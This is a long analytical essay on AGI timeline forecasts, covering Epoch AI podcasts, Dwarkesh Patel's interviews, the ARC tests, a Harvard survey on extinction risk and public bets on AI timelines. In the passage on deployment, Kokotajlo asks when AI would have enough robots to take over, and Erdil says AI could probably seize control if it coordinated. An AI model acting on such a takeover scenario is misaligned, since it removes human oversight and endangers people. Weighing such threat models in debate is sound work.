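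Erdil used chess to put a number on this. A middling club player has a rating of about 1200 and a world champion about 2800. He said computers needed about five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) more computing power to climb from the lower rating to the higher one. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so the gap between players must be an accident of genes, training and culture in a species that evolution never selected for chess. By contrast, people differ much less in how well they run or use a fork.

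In his April 2025 essay, Erdil applied the argument to cost. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on tasks for which evolution had prepared people better. The first AI able to do all remote work might then be no faster or cheaper than the people it replaced.

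The weak step in the argument is inferring that a task is hard for computers because people vary little in their ability to do it. Nearly everyone can count to ten, and so can any computer. Erdil accepted that there were counterexamples and claimed only a tendency. In January 2026, Arvind Narayanan went further in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, arguing that nobody had ever tested the paradox. He argued that AI researchers notice the tasks that fit it and ignore those that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until a breakthrough in about 2012.

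Erdil could explain vision by adding a condition already in his 2024 essay, that AI masters a skill sooner if developers can train it on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The condition makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute, since plentiful data can explain almost any exception.

### Models that knew what to do and couldn't do it

Erdil thought the most important ordinary skill was agency, the ability to carry out a plan and change it when something goes wrong. Over five years, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world at competitive programming, but he saw far slower progress in agency.

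His favorite example was Anthropic's model Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave called Mt. Moon, although it had read enough walkthroughs to tell a stuck child what to do. When models went through the wrong door in such games, they often concluded that the game was broken. Barnett had seen similar behavior in Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a computer. It would read the same page repeatedly or fail to find the button for the next one.

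Barnett thought the main obstacle was that models lost track of long conversations. Erdil replied with two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models. In the first, one of a set of numbered files contains a password, each look costs a dollar, and if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. The models opened files at random. In the second, the password is worth $3 and could be in any of ten files. Finding it takes more than five looks on average, so it is better not to play. The models usually played and lost money.

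Barnett expected AI to solve this class of puzzles within a few years. People kept proposing tests that showed models' limits, and the models kept passing them. In about a year, models had gone from little better than guessing to beating graduate students on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Erdil objected that each solved puzzle was replaced by another that was no harder for a person, so he couldn't tell how many were left. "I'm agreeing with every point you're saying", Barnett said, but he still expected developers to fix the faults. When Erdil asked how to extrapolate that, Barnett admitted that doing so relied heavily on intuition.

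### How many breakthroughs remained

Barnett suggested a rough way to estimate the time left, by counting the areas AI had yet to master. He said AI had mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s and language in the early 2020s, and was now mastering mathematics and reasoning. If only three or four such areas were left, another 10 to 15 years might be enough.

Erdil answered that computing power had grown by about nine orders of magnitude while AI made breakthroughs in those three areas, or about three orders of magnitude for each. He expected it to grow by a little more than three more by 2030, enough for perhaps one more breakthrough, and then to grow more slowly. Barnett called this a very good point. Erdil also doubted that the next area would be agency, or that only a few were left. He said people had often thought that one more ability would be enough for AI to transform the economy,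 but found other gaps once AI had that ability.

This is a good reply to Barnett's arithmetic, but three past breakthroughs are too few to establish a rate, and someone else could divide the same history into two areas or six.

Erdil had no trend in agency to extend, so he fell back on a broad estimate of how much computation evolution might have used to produce such skills. He had defended reasoning from first principles in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, where he used it against people who expected too little from AI. In the podcast, it made him more cautious, because many of the possible amounts of computation were far beyond what companies could afford by 2030.

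He nevertheless gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade. He would have said 20–25% if computing power were what mattered most. He also thought the next five years were the most likely five-year period for this to happen, because computing power would grow fastest then. Barnett agreed that the probability was concentrated in the near future and thought the two of them were using the same model with different numbers.

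One of those numbers was how much data an agent would need. Erdil was more than 80% sure that the models of the time could become capable agents if someone from the future supplied a trillion tokens (fragments of text) recording AI systems making plans and carrying them out. Nobody had such data, and he couldn't say what it would cost to produce. Barnett suggested training a model on recordings of people at work until it succeeded occasionally, then training it repeatedly on its own successes. Erdil thought this was probably the most promising method.

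Barnett attributed much of their disagreement to transfer. If models can apply what they learned from ordinary text to new kinds of work, they need far fewer recordings. Erdil thought the evidence pointed to narrow transfer. Models could combine obscure theorems to solve a problem, but he had never seen one propose an original mathematical definition that seemed interesting. Barnett was more impressed by the fluent conversation that training on text had unexpectedly produced.

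### Research breakthroughs or broad automation

Erdil and Barnett spent more than half of the episode on subjects they agreed about, such as wages, war and the future of human values, and much of that time they were criticizing people who weren't there. They also agreed on how AI would transform the economy, expecting most of the value to come from AI doing ordinary jobs everywhere rather than from the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei had said would speed up science.

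Erdil and Barnett had made the case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American workers' productivity since 1988, while additional equipment and other capital accounted for about half. Research jobs also involve much more than reasoning. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, Erdil and Barnett judged that AI could do six by reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. They concluded that AI able to replace researchers would already be able to replace most other workers.

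In the podcast, Erdil used Napoleon to explain why more geniuses might not help much. The Duke of Wellington supposedly said that Napoleon's leadership was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons in the same army would not be worth 400,000. Similarly, Erdil argued, a thousand brilliant AI researchers would end up waiting for experiments. In April, he gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, AI algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much more computing power.

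Past growth can't settle this, because nobody has multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand. The essay acknowledges that there is no good estimate of how much extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. The episode shows that doubts about a research explosion don't have to lead to a long timeline, since Barnett shared those doubts and his median timeline was still less than half as long as Erdil's.

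Both also thought most economists expected far too little from AI. Erdil guessed that AI would make economic output in 2030 about 5% higher than it would otherwise be. The economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated 0.5% or 0.6% over ten years, which Erdil blamed on the assumption that AI would stay much as it was. That criticism doesn't apply to the economists Jones and Tonetti, who assume that automation continues. They find that its acceleration raises output by only 4% by 2040, because in their model the tasks that people still do limit total output.

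### Whether either of them moved

Neither Erdil nor Barnett gave a new date at the end. Erdil said a clear and rapid trend on a test of agency that he trusted would change his view. He would be especially impressed if models became good at Pokémon games for which they had no walkthrough, and said this would affect him more than revenue growth had. Barnett named no test. He came closest when he admitted some unease that people kept predicting a solution to models' poor long-term memory and none had arrived.

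Four weeks later, Erdil's essay gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, down from the "maybe 30 years" he had given in the podcast. He didn't attribute the difference to Barnett. Besides the revenue curve, he relied on an estimate that in 20 years the world's data centers could do about ten times as much computation as all human brains combined. Either he had changed his mind, or a ten-year difference was within the margin of error of his forecasts.

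### Epoch's forecast to 2040

Epoch returned to the subject on 4 September 2025 with its director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman. They extended current trends to build a single story of what was most likely to happen. They argued over the details but didn't represent opposite camps.

| By | Most likely course of events |
|---|---|
| 2030 | The largest training run uses about 1,000 times as much computing power as in 2025, and AI writes nearly all code |
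| 2035 | AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and the economy grows by 10% a year |
| 2038 | Companies have built at least 100 million robots |
| 2040 | Change is too fast to forecast |

The 2030 figure matches the one in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. After that, Edelman expected construction to slow progress, with each tenfold increase in scale taking a year longer than the one before. A thousandfold increase would take six years (1 + 2 + 3).

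Edelman's date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2035, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2027 and 2045 or 2050. Sevilla gave 2034 as the single most likely year, but his median was perhaps a decade later because he saw more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. That median was about 19 years away, close to the 20 years in Erdil's essay, although 2034 alone would suggest a view closer to Barnett's.

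For the years after 2035, Sevilla and Edelman identified three cruxes:

- **How fast companies can build robots.** At $100,000 each, $100 billion buys only a million. One of them compared this with world car production, which they put at about 100,000 a year. The real figure is around 90 million vehicles, so the comparison suggests that mass production could be much easier than they thought.
- **How much science gains from more researchers.** Edelman suggested that a thousand times as many could achieve a decade's progress in one year. Sevilla found that "wild", and Edelman retreated to perhaps three years' progress in a typical field.
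- **How much intelligence beyond the human level is worth.** Sevilla guessed that if everyone were as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, the world might move twice as fast, but not 100 times. Edelman was unsure what would happen with AI far above that level.

They also shared Erdil's view that better algorithms depend on large experiments. Edelman thought that if this were wrong, superintelligence would come very soon after AI could replace AI researchers, much as in "AI 2027".

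The researchers changed their minds more easily in response to specific facts than to general arguments. Sevilla had expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year. Edelman pointed out that Elon Musk's company xAI had trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips, although its cluster had more. Sevilla then moved "a bit" toward the view that growth was already slowing.

Edelman wanted the story on record so that people could compare it with events two years later. AI would look far more impressive by then even if progress was slow, and people might shorten their timelines just because they were impressed. Writing down expectations also helps with Barnett's challenge, because forecasters can then tell surprises from progress they had already expected.

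### How the evidence looks in late 2026

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than either episode suggested. Sevilla expected AI to do most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030. The Decoder reported that eight months later, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This fits Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox, which put mathematics among the first skills AI would master, and he had already said that mathematics mattered little to his timeline.

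The evidence on agency should matter more to Erdil. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of the mostly software-based tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour when Erdil and Barnett spoke, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. This is the kind of clear, rapid trend Erdil asked for, although he had in mind unfamiliar games rather than software tasks with checkable answers.

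AI looked less impressive at everyday office work early in the year. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of the group's writers asked a browser agent to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It copied part of the text to one of them and handled the footnotes badly. The writer gave a 50% chance that AI would manage the whole job by mid-2028. This was one person's test of one agent, and newer models have come out since.

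Barnett's view of AI mastering whole areas one after another has had less support. According to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026), MIT researchers examined thousands of real work tasks and found that AI was improving steadily across them, without sudden surges. If so, forecasters may be able to use the trend that Erdil said was missing instead of guessing how many breakthroughs are left.

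Revenue, the measure that had shifted Erdil's views most, has kept growing quickly. Fortune reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Erdil had expected OpenAI to earn in all of 2025.

Economic growth is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country. Epoch thinks the gap could reach two percentage points by 2028. Official figures could then show 3% growth when the economy was actually growing at 5%, the threshold Erdil and Barnett used.

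## Podcast interviews that set one camp against the other

Erdil and Barnett could answer each other immediately, but in most long interviews about AGI, guests hear the other side's arguments only from the host. Dwarkesh Patel released a pair of such interviews in April 2025. In the first, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, released on 3 April, he interviewed Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo about their new scenario, "AI 2027". Two weeks later he released an equally long conversation with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize.

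| | Alexander and Kokotajlo | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Date | AI does all AI research by mid-2027, superintelligence by 2028 | AI can do all remote work around 2045 (Erdil) or about five years sooner (Besiroglu) |
| Faster research without more chips | Algorithms improve 25 times as fast once AI does the whole research job | Doubtful, because research needs chips for experiments |
| Main delay after that | About a year to build a robot economy | Upgrading supply chains and collecting data across the whole economy |
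| Growth | A million new robots a month within a year | More than 30% a year |

The second episode's title says AGI is 30 years away, but Erdil's estimate was 20. The table also makes each pair look more united than it was. Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario. He called that pace Kokotajlo's estimate and said he was defending it against people who thought it impossible.

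### Can research speed itself up without more chips?

Kokotajlo expected research to accelerate continuously. He estimated that by the time AI could outperform the best human programmers, algorithms would be improving about five times as fast. Chips would still arrive at the usual rate, so overall progress would be only about 2.5 times as fast. Once AI could do the whole research job, algorithms would improve 25 times as fast. Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as a forecast for 2070 or 2100 in which the last 50 to 70 years of progress happen in 2027 and 2028. Without the acceleration, their timeline would be longer than Erdil's.

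Patel told them he doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI back. His contacts said that only 20 to 30 people at a lab worked on the core of training its models. He argued that if more people would help, Google would move its smartest staff onto the problem. He also made the same comparison with Napoleon that Erdil had made on Epoch's podcast.

Kokotajlo accepted most of this. His estimate of 25 already assumed that a huge number of extra researchers would add little. He expected most of the gain to come from AI that thinks 20 to 90 times as fast as people and has better "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running.

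In the second interview, Patel argued Kokotajlo's side. Kokotajlo had told him that small startups with a clear vision beat big companies, and Patel made a similar point by noting that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far fewer chips. Erdil replied that a badly run lab wastes its chips, so a lab can be short of either good ideas or computing power. He wanted to know how far software could improve if AI supplied unlimited ideas while the number of chips stayed the same.

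Besiroglu thought the historical record favored chips. He said ordinary software had improved by about 30% a year, roughly in step with hardware, and AI algorithms had done the same until the deep learning era, when both sped up together. He added that important inventions tended to come from labs with many chips, and that several of them, including the transformer design behind today's language models, made better use of chips. Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other. This is a fair criticism of the first point but doesn't address the others.

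Patel then relayed a survey in which Kokotajlo had asked human AI researchers how much they would get done with a thirtieth of their computing power. They said about a third as much as usual. AIs that did this research while thinking 30 times as fast as humans would have a thirtieth of the usual computing power for each hour of thought. If they made a third of the normal progress per hour of thought, they would still advance ten times as fast (30 × 1/3).

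Erdil answered that one researcher with few chips can still use what better-equipped colleagues discover. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less computing power. This is a good reason to distrust the tenfold figure, but it also leaves Erdil without direct evidence for his own view. Besiroglu agreed that the data were poor. He thought the labs might have better data because they give their training teams different numbers of people and chips, but none had published the results.

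Patel asked both pairs for a historical case in which people had raised output quickly by increasing only one input. Kokotajlo suggested the Industrial Revolution, when machines multiplied much faster than people, but admitted that he was improvising. Erdil said that a brilliant general with 100 soldiers won't get very far. Neither gave a figure that could settle the question.

Besiroglu said that if AGI arrived in 2027, a software-only explosion would probably have been the cause, because there would not have been time to build enough chips. Someone who changes their mind about either the arrival date or the speed of research should therefore usually change it about the other.

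### What would slow deployment?

The economist Tyler Cowen had told Patel on an earlier episode that regulation and other bottlenecks would keep even brilliant AI from changing the economy quickly. Alexander thought this might be right in a peaceful world. But in the scenario, the United States and China reach superintelligence at about the same time, and each government waives its rules for fear of falling behind. AI gets special economic zones, perhaps in deserts, where it can build factories.

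Alexander based that construction speed on American car factories in the Second World War, which took about three years to go from the first decision to making a bomber every hour. He guessed that superintelligent managers facing less bureaucracy could convert factories to make robots three times as fast, which gives the one year in the table. The factor of three is the weakest part of the estimate, since Alexander said it assumed everything went right.

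Patel replied that inventions often depend on progress in unrelated industries. He argued that if curing cancer requires detailed computer simulations of cells, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have had to invent decades' worth of better chips. Kokotajlo asked him when robots and automated factories could keep going without humans, assuming superintelligence arrived in early 2028. Patel said perhaps 2040. "Ten years, basically, instead of one year", Kokotajlo answered, adding that they agreed on the core model.

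Erdil and Besiroglu shared Patel's view that invention takes physical testing and infrastructure. Thomas Edison, for example, had to test many filaments before the light bulb was practical, and then build power stations because homes had no electricity. Erdil thought a self-contained city of robot factories was more plausible than a software-only explosion, but less efficient than using existing supply chains. AI would also need data that it could get most easily by working throughout the economy.

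They worried little more than Alexander did about regulation, and for a similar reason. Strict rules on housing or nuclear power remain partly because loosening them would not double the economy. The gains from AI would be far larger, and countries that allowed it would pull ahead. Erdil still thought it reasonable to give a 10–20% chance that a global agreement would prevent explosive growth. He also expected companies to adopt AI workers quickly once they could replace a whole employee, since new human employees rarely need more than six months to become productive.

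Patel also relayed Kokotajlo's question about when AI would have enough robots and physical power to take over. Erdil questioned the idea of a separate AI economy, which he thought followed from Kokotajlo's belief in a software explosion. He then said AI would "eventually" run most of the economy and could probably seize control if it coordinated. Kokotajlo had wanted a specific year, and Patel gave him one when Kokotajlo asked him much the same question in person.

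### The long-timeline guests expected explosive growth

The two pairs disagreed much less about growth than about dates. In his description of the second episode, Patel wrote of the economy doubling every year or two, while the figure discussed in the episode is growth of more than 30% a year. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, and doubling every two years requires growth of 41%.

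Besiroglu derived a fast rate of economic growth from the price of a chip. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly matching some estimates for the human brain, and cost around $30,000. If it could run software as good as the brain's, it could earn a worker's wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in four to seven months. Owners could then spend the earnings on more chips. He concluded that the economy might double in about a year.

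This calculation shows how a forecaster can predict both a late date and extreme growth, since growth stays slow until the software exists. But it assumes constant wages, although millions of artificial workers would probably lower them, and it leaves out electricity and buildings.

Erdil also used standard economic estimates to explain why growth needs more than one input. If output rises with labor to the power of 0.6 and with capital to the power of 0.3, output grows by about 52% when only the workforce doubles, 23% when only capital doubles, and 87% when both double. China grew around 10% a year mainly by adding capital and adopting technology, without a comparable increase in workers. AI would add workers as well. Alexander had given Patel much the same account, and Xander also argued this in FRI's adversarial collaboration.

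Patel raised Cowen's point that the slowest-growing parts of an economy hold back the rest. Besiroglu and Erdil accepted it in principle but wanted to know which tasks AI could not do, how much of the economy those tasks made up and how badly a shortage of them would limit everything else. They had used a similar bottleneck argument against the software explosion, and admitted that the numbers there were poor too.

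### What each side expected to see first

The guests made similar near-term predictions. Kokotajlo expected that by the end of 2025 agents would have mostly stopped making basic mouse errors, but that an agent asked to organize an office party would still make "hilarious mistakes". Erdil thought agents would probably be able to book a flight by then. Seven months later, Kokotajlo and his colleagues agreed in a joint essay with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might still fail to book a flight at the end of 2029.

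Erdil didn't think flight booking mattered much, because even travel agents spend most of their time on other things. Patel replied that other computer work is made up of such tasks, and Erdil answered that putting them together is the hard part. He had made the same argument about agency to Barnett.

Besiroglu named two observations that would change his mind. One was an AI that could finish an arbitrary video game released after the AI's training ended, for which no guides existed. The other was OpenAI's revenue reaching about $500 billion. He gave revenue of $100 billion a 40% chance and said it would not shift his view much. No opponent was there to propose a date or a bet, so the tests stayed open-ended.

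### François Chollet's test

Ten months earlier, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, Patel had spent much of an interview arguing that bigger language models might lead to AGI. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought they never would. He had designed ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of small grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Average people scored about 85%, and Chollet and Mike Knoop were launching a million-dollar prize for an AI that could do as well.

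Chollet argued that language models store a huge number of solution patterns and fetch the one that fits, whereas intelligence is the ability to make a new one. He said a model could decode a message with its letters shifted by three or five places, which are common examples online, but not one shifted by nine. Patel countered that Google's Gemini had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a dictionary and a grammar book. Chollet assumed that it had reused a pattern from its training data. Because that explanation could account for almost any success, he needed a test made of unfamiliar puzzles.

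He also distinguished AGI from automation. He said that memorization could automate nearly any job that never changes, but that most work involves constant novelty. He predicted there would be more software engineers in five years. By his definition, AI could do much of the world's remote work without being AGI.

*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* lists three times Patel asked why the best model wouldn't master the test within a year. Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80%. He said that if one did so without training on material meant to anticipate the test, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI.

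Six months later, in December 2024, the test's organizer, ARC Prize, announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3. The model reached 87.5% at its most expensive setting, though OpenAI had trained it on some of ARC's public practice puzzles. Chollet had been wrong about the score, but because of his condition about training, people could still dispute what it meant. By March 2026, The Decoder considered both ARC and its harder successor effectively saturated, largely because of software developers built around the models.

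Chollet (2026) then introduced a third version, in which an AI must explore an unfamiliar game-like environment and work out the goal without instructions. People could solve every environment, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put the two models at 0.43% and 0.18%, and companies have since released much stronger models. This version is close to the test Besiroglu asked for, so rapid progress on it should change his view more than the first ARC result did.

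Each new version makes it harder to use the series as a timeline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and describes the tests as measuring the remaining gap. A high score on one test shows that AI has closed part of that gap, but not how many more tests will follow.

### What Patel concluded

In June 2025, Patel (2025) published two dates at which he would take a 50/50 bet. He chose 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He chose 2032 for AI that can learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work.

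His main reason for not expecting AGI sooner was that models did not learn from experience in this way. He had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast, and said this work had lengthened his timelines. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. He thought that without progress on this problem, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

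He nevertheless summed up AGI timelines as "this decade or bust". Like Erdil, he expected computing power to grow more slowly after about 2030, and he thought the yearly chance of AGI would then fall sharply.

His 2032 date falls between those of his April guests, though the dates are for different milestones. Nobody can tell how much the interviews changed his views, because he had not published comparable dates beforehand. He said only that he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing for the first interview.

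The exchange in the comments under the essay was more direct than either interview. A commenter, apparently Kokotajlo, agreed that learning on the job was the only serious disagreement and gave a median of the end of 2028. He argued that AI able to outperform human programmers would speed up the research needed to solve the problem. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose median for dramatic change was about 2032, thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people.

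Patel put the question to later guests, including Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in October 2025. thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy said it felt like a decade, based on 15 years of experience with predictions. The episode's title says AGI is a decade away, but Willison notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy began by discussing agents good enough to work like an employee or intern. A decade is a more cautious forecast for such agents than for AGI.

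In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make the labs' costly training in particular skills pointless, or AGI is not imminent. Greenblatt's comment had already suggested a third possibility, that AI trained specifically in AI research could solve the problem of learning on the job.

### Who changed their minds in one audience

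*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how listeners responded to a similar format. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

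About 180 people came, and 89 completed anonymous surveys both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

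| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result in the "expert" row comes from two people who lowered their answers. The rest of the pattern fits FRI's adversarial collaboration, where participants who already knew the arguments barely changed their views. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just heard something surprising may have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

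The newcomers' shift is unlikely to be chance. Nine people with a little familiarity changed their answer, and all nine raised it. That would happen once in 512 times if each direction were equally likely. But it doesn't show that they found the arguments sound. They had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the only guest argued for one side, and the speaker and the moderator wrote the study. Some listeners may also have felt pressure to agree. There was no second event with a skeptical guest for comparison.

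The study is only indirect evidence about timelines, because nobody gave a date for AGI. Its main question also had no deadline, so a listener who moved their expected date for AGI from 2030 to 2060 could still have raised their estimate of the danger.

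## Public bets on AI timelines

A bet requires an agreed wording and a date, which the tests in Patel's interviews lacked, and the loser has to pay. In February 2026, the essayist Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander that the economy would remain "normal" for three years. The blog post *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* puts his stake at $5,000. DeBoer relied on measures such as unemployment, wages and output because, as Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy*, he thought that terms like AGI have no scientific definition and let people change the criteria later.

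People whose AGI timelines differ by decades have still found it hard to bet on AGI itself, largely because AGI might change the value of money.

### Why even odds aren't even

Suppose two people stake $1,000 each on whether AGI will arrive by a certain date. The short-timeline bettor wins if it does, but money may be worth less to them by then, because everyone is rich or because everyone is dead. Let v be the value of a dollar after AGI as a fraction of its value today, and p the bettor's probability that AGI will arrive in time. The bettor expects to gain p × v × $1,000 and to lose (1 − p) × $1,000, so the bet is worth taking only if:

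p × v > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + v)

Someone betting on AGI at even odds needs a probability above 50% if money keeps its full value after AGI. The threshold rises to 80% if a dollar after AGI is worth a quarter of a dollar today, and to 91% if it is worth a tenth. Someone can therefore think AGI is more likely than not and still be right to refuse an even bet.

The same discount helps the doubter, who only has to pay once money has lost most of its value. With v at 0.25, even someone who gives AGI a 70% chance should be willing to bet against it at even odds. Doubters therefore risk little by challenging short-timeline forecasters to a bet, and neither the challenge nor a refusal reveals much about anyone's forecast.

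Better odds lower the threshold to 1 / (1 + k × v), where k is the number of dollars the doubter stakes for each dollar from the other side. At 4 to 1, the threshold is 20% if money keeps its value (v = 1) and 50% if v is 0.25.

### Paying the winner first

The usual remedy is for the doubter to pay at the start. Suppose the doubter pays $1,000 now, and the short-timeline bettor repays a larger sum, R, in five years if there is no AGI by then. At 5% interest, $1,000 would grow to $1,276 in that time.

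- The bettor gives AGI a 60% chance, and so has a 40% chance of having to repay. The deal is worthwhile if 0.4 × R is below $1,276, which allows an R of up to about $3,190.
- The doubter gives AGI a 10% chance, and so has a 90% chance of getting the money back. The deal is worthwhile if 0.9 × R is above $1,276, which requires an R of at least about $1,420.

At any sum in between, such as $2,000, both expect to come out ahead.

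The $3,190 limit applies only if the bettor spends the $1,000 while money is still useful. Someone who invests it instead, and who thinks money will be worthless after AGI, benefits only if AGI doesn't come. They should promise no more than $1,276, which is less than the doubter would accept.

The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance for a bet on whether the world would end by 2030. Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, copied the idea in 2024 in a bet with Gregory Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and would probably kill everyone. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000 plus inflation, payable the following month.

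Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, calculated that he would break even if he expected to receive 60% of the €20,000, because shares had historically returned about 5% a year after inflation, or 20% over the length of the bet. He expected to receive 90%. By the same arithmetic, Colbourn had to put the chance of doom above 40% to prefer the bet to going without the money, and his estimate was about 50%.

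Critics objected that Colbourn could have borrowed the money more cheaply. Doubling a sum in under four years amounts to about 21% interest a year on top of inflation. Colbourn had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him, but he could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at around 10%. At that rate he would owe about €14,200 instead of more than €20,000, and he wouldn't have to repay either debt if humanity went extinct. Colbourn replied that those loans were also risky, and that he mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. One reader thought this motive slightly harmful, because people can't learn what a bettor believes from a bet made partly for publicity.

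The doubter in such a deal also has to trust the other person to repay. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for a repayment, and one participant had heard that a contract secured on a house wouldn't be enforceable. Colbourn answered that breaking promises for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger. If the doubter in the $1,000 example sees a 20% chance of not being repaid, the lowest acceptable repayment rises from $1,420 to about $1,770.

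### Why Kokotajlo declined, and the doubters' answer

Kokotajlo considered bets of this kind when his median for a "point of no return" was still 2030. He concluded that he would be better off with a low-interest loan, no matter how good the odds were and even if the other side paid first.

In the $1,000 example, a five-year loan at 7% would cost about $1,400 to repay, slightly less than the doubter's minimum of $1,420. A bank doesn't charge extra for the chance that AGI will make the debt meaningless, so a doubter can't easily offer better terms. At 10%, the loan would cost about $1,610, which leaves some room for a bet unless the doubter also worries about getting paid.

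Kokotajlo added that he didn't need more money. He wanted knowledge and help, and wondered about a trade in which people with longer timelines would act as if his were correct for five years, after which he would act as if theirs were. He later turned down another offer because it amounted to losing money, on average, to prove his sincerity. He said he had already done that several times, but remained open to any bet that would benefit him.

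A commenter under a forum copy of Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* answered for the doubters that short-timeline forecasters should take bank loans until another loan is no longer worth having, and then take the bet as well. The commenter accepted that this wouldn't work for people who are certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, but considered that view extreme. Grilo made the same point to Colbourn's critics.

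The answer is correct for someone who can't borrow enough and has an urgent use for the money, as Colbourn did, but not for Kokotajlo, who said that extra money would hardly help him.

Grilo has kept looking for takers. He offered a $10,000 bet at even odds on whether Metaculus would declare by the end of 2028 that superintelligent AI had arrived. One reader replied that Metaculus might close, change the question or recognize superintelligence years late, any of which would hurt only the side betting on short timelines. Grilo was willing to agree to a later date. He repeated his general offer to Cotra in a comment on her predictions for 2026, which first appeared in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

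One researcher made a counteroffer in which Grilo would pay $50,000 immediately and get $75,000 back if AI couldn't replace a typical senior software engineer by 2031. Grilo declined, partly because $50,000 was a large share of his savings and partly because he also expected AI to do most software engineering by then. He doubted that explosive economic growth would follow, so the proposed bet would not have addressed their disagreement.

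### Seven milestones well short of AGI

Another way around the problem is to bet on something that should happen before AGI, while money is still worth having. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu did this in April 2022, in response to a forum post that gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, bet that no more than one of these would happen by a given date:

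- AI scores above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam.
- AI scores above 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator.
- AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in a coding test called APPS on the first try.
- AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A company trains one model with $1 billion worth of hardware or more than 10³⁰ operations.
- A robot reliably handles a load of dishes at close to human speed.
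- A self-driving Tesla makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

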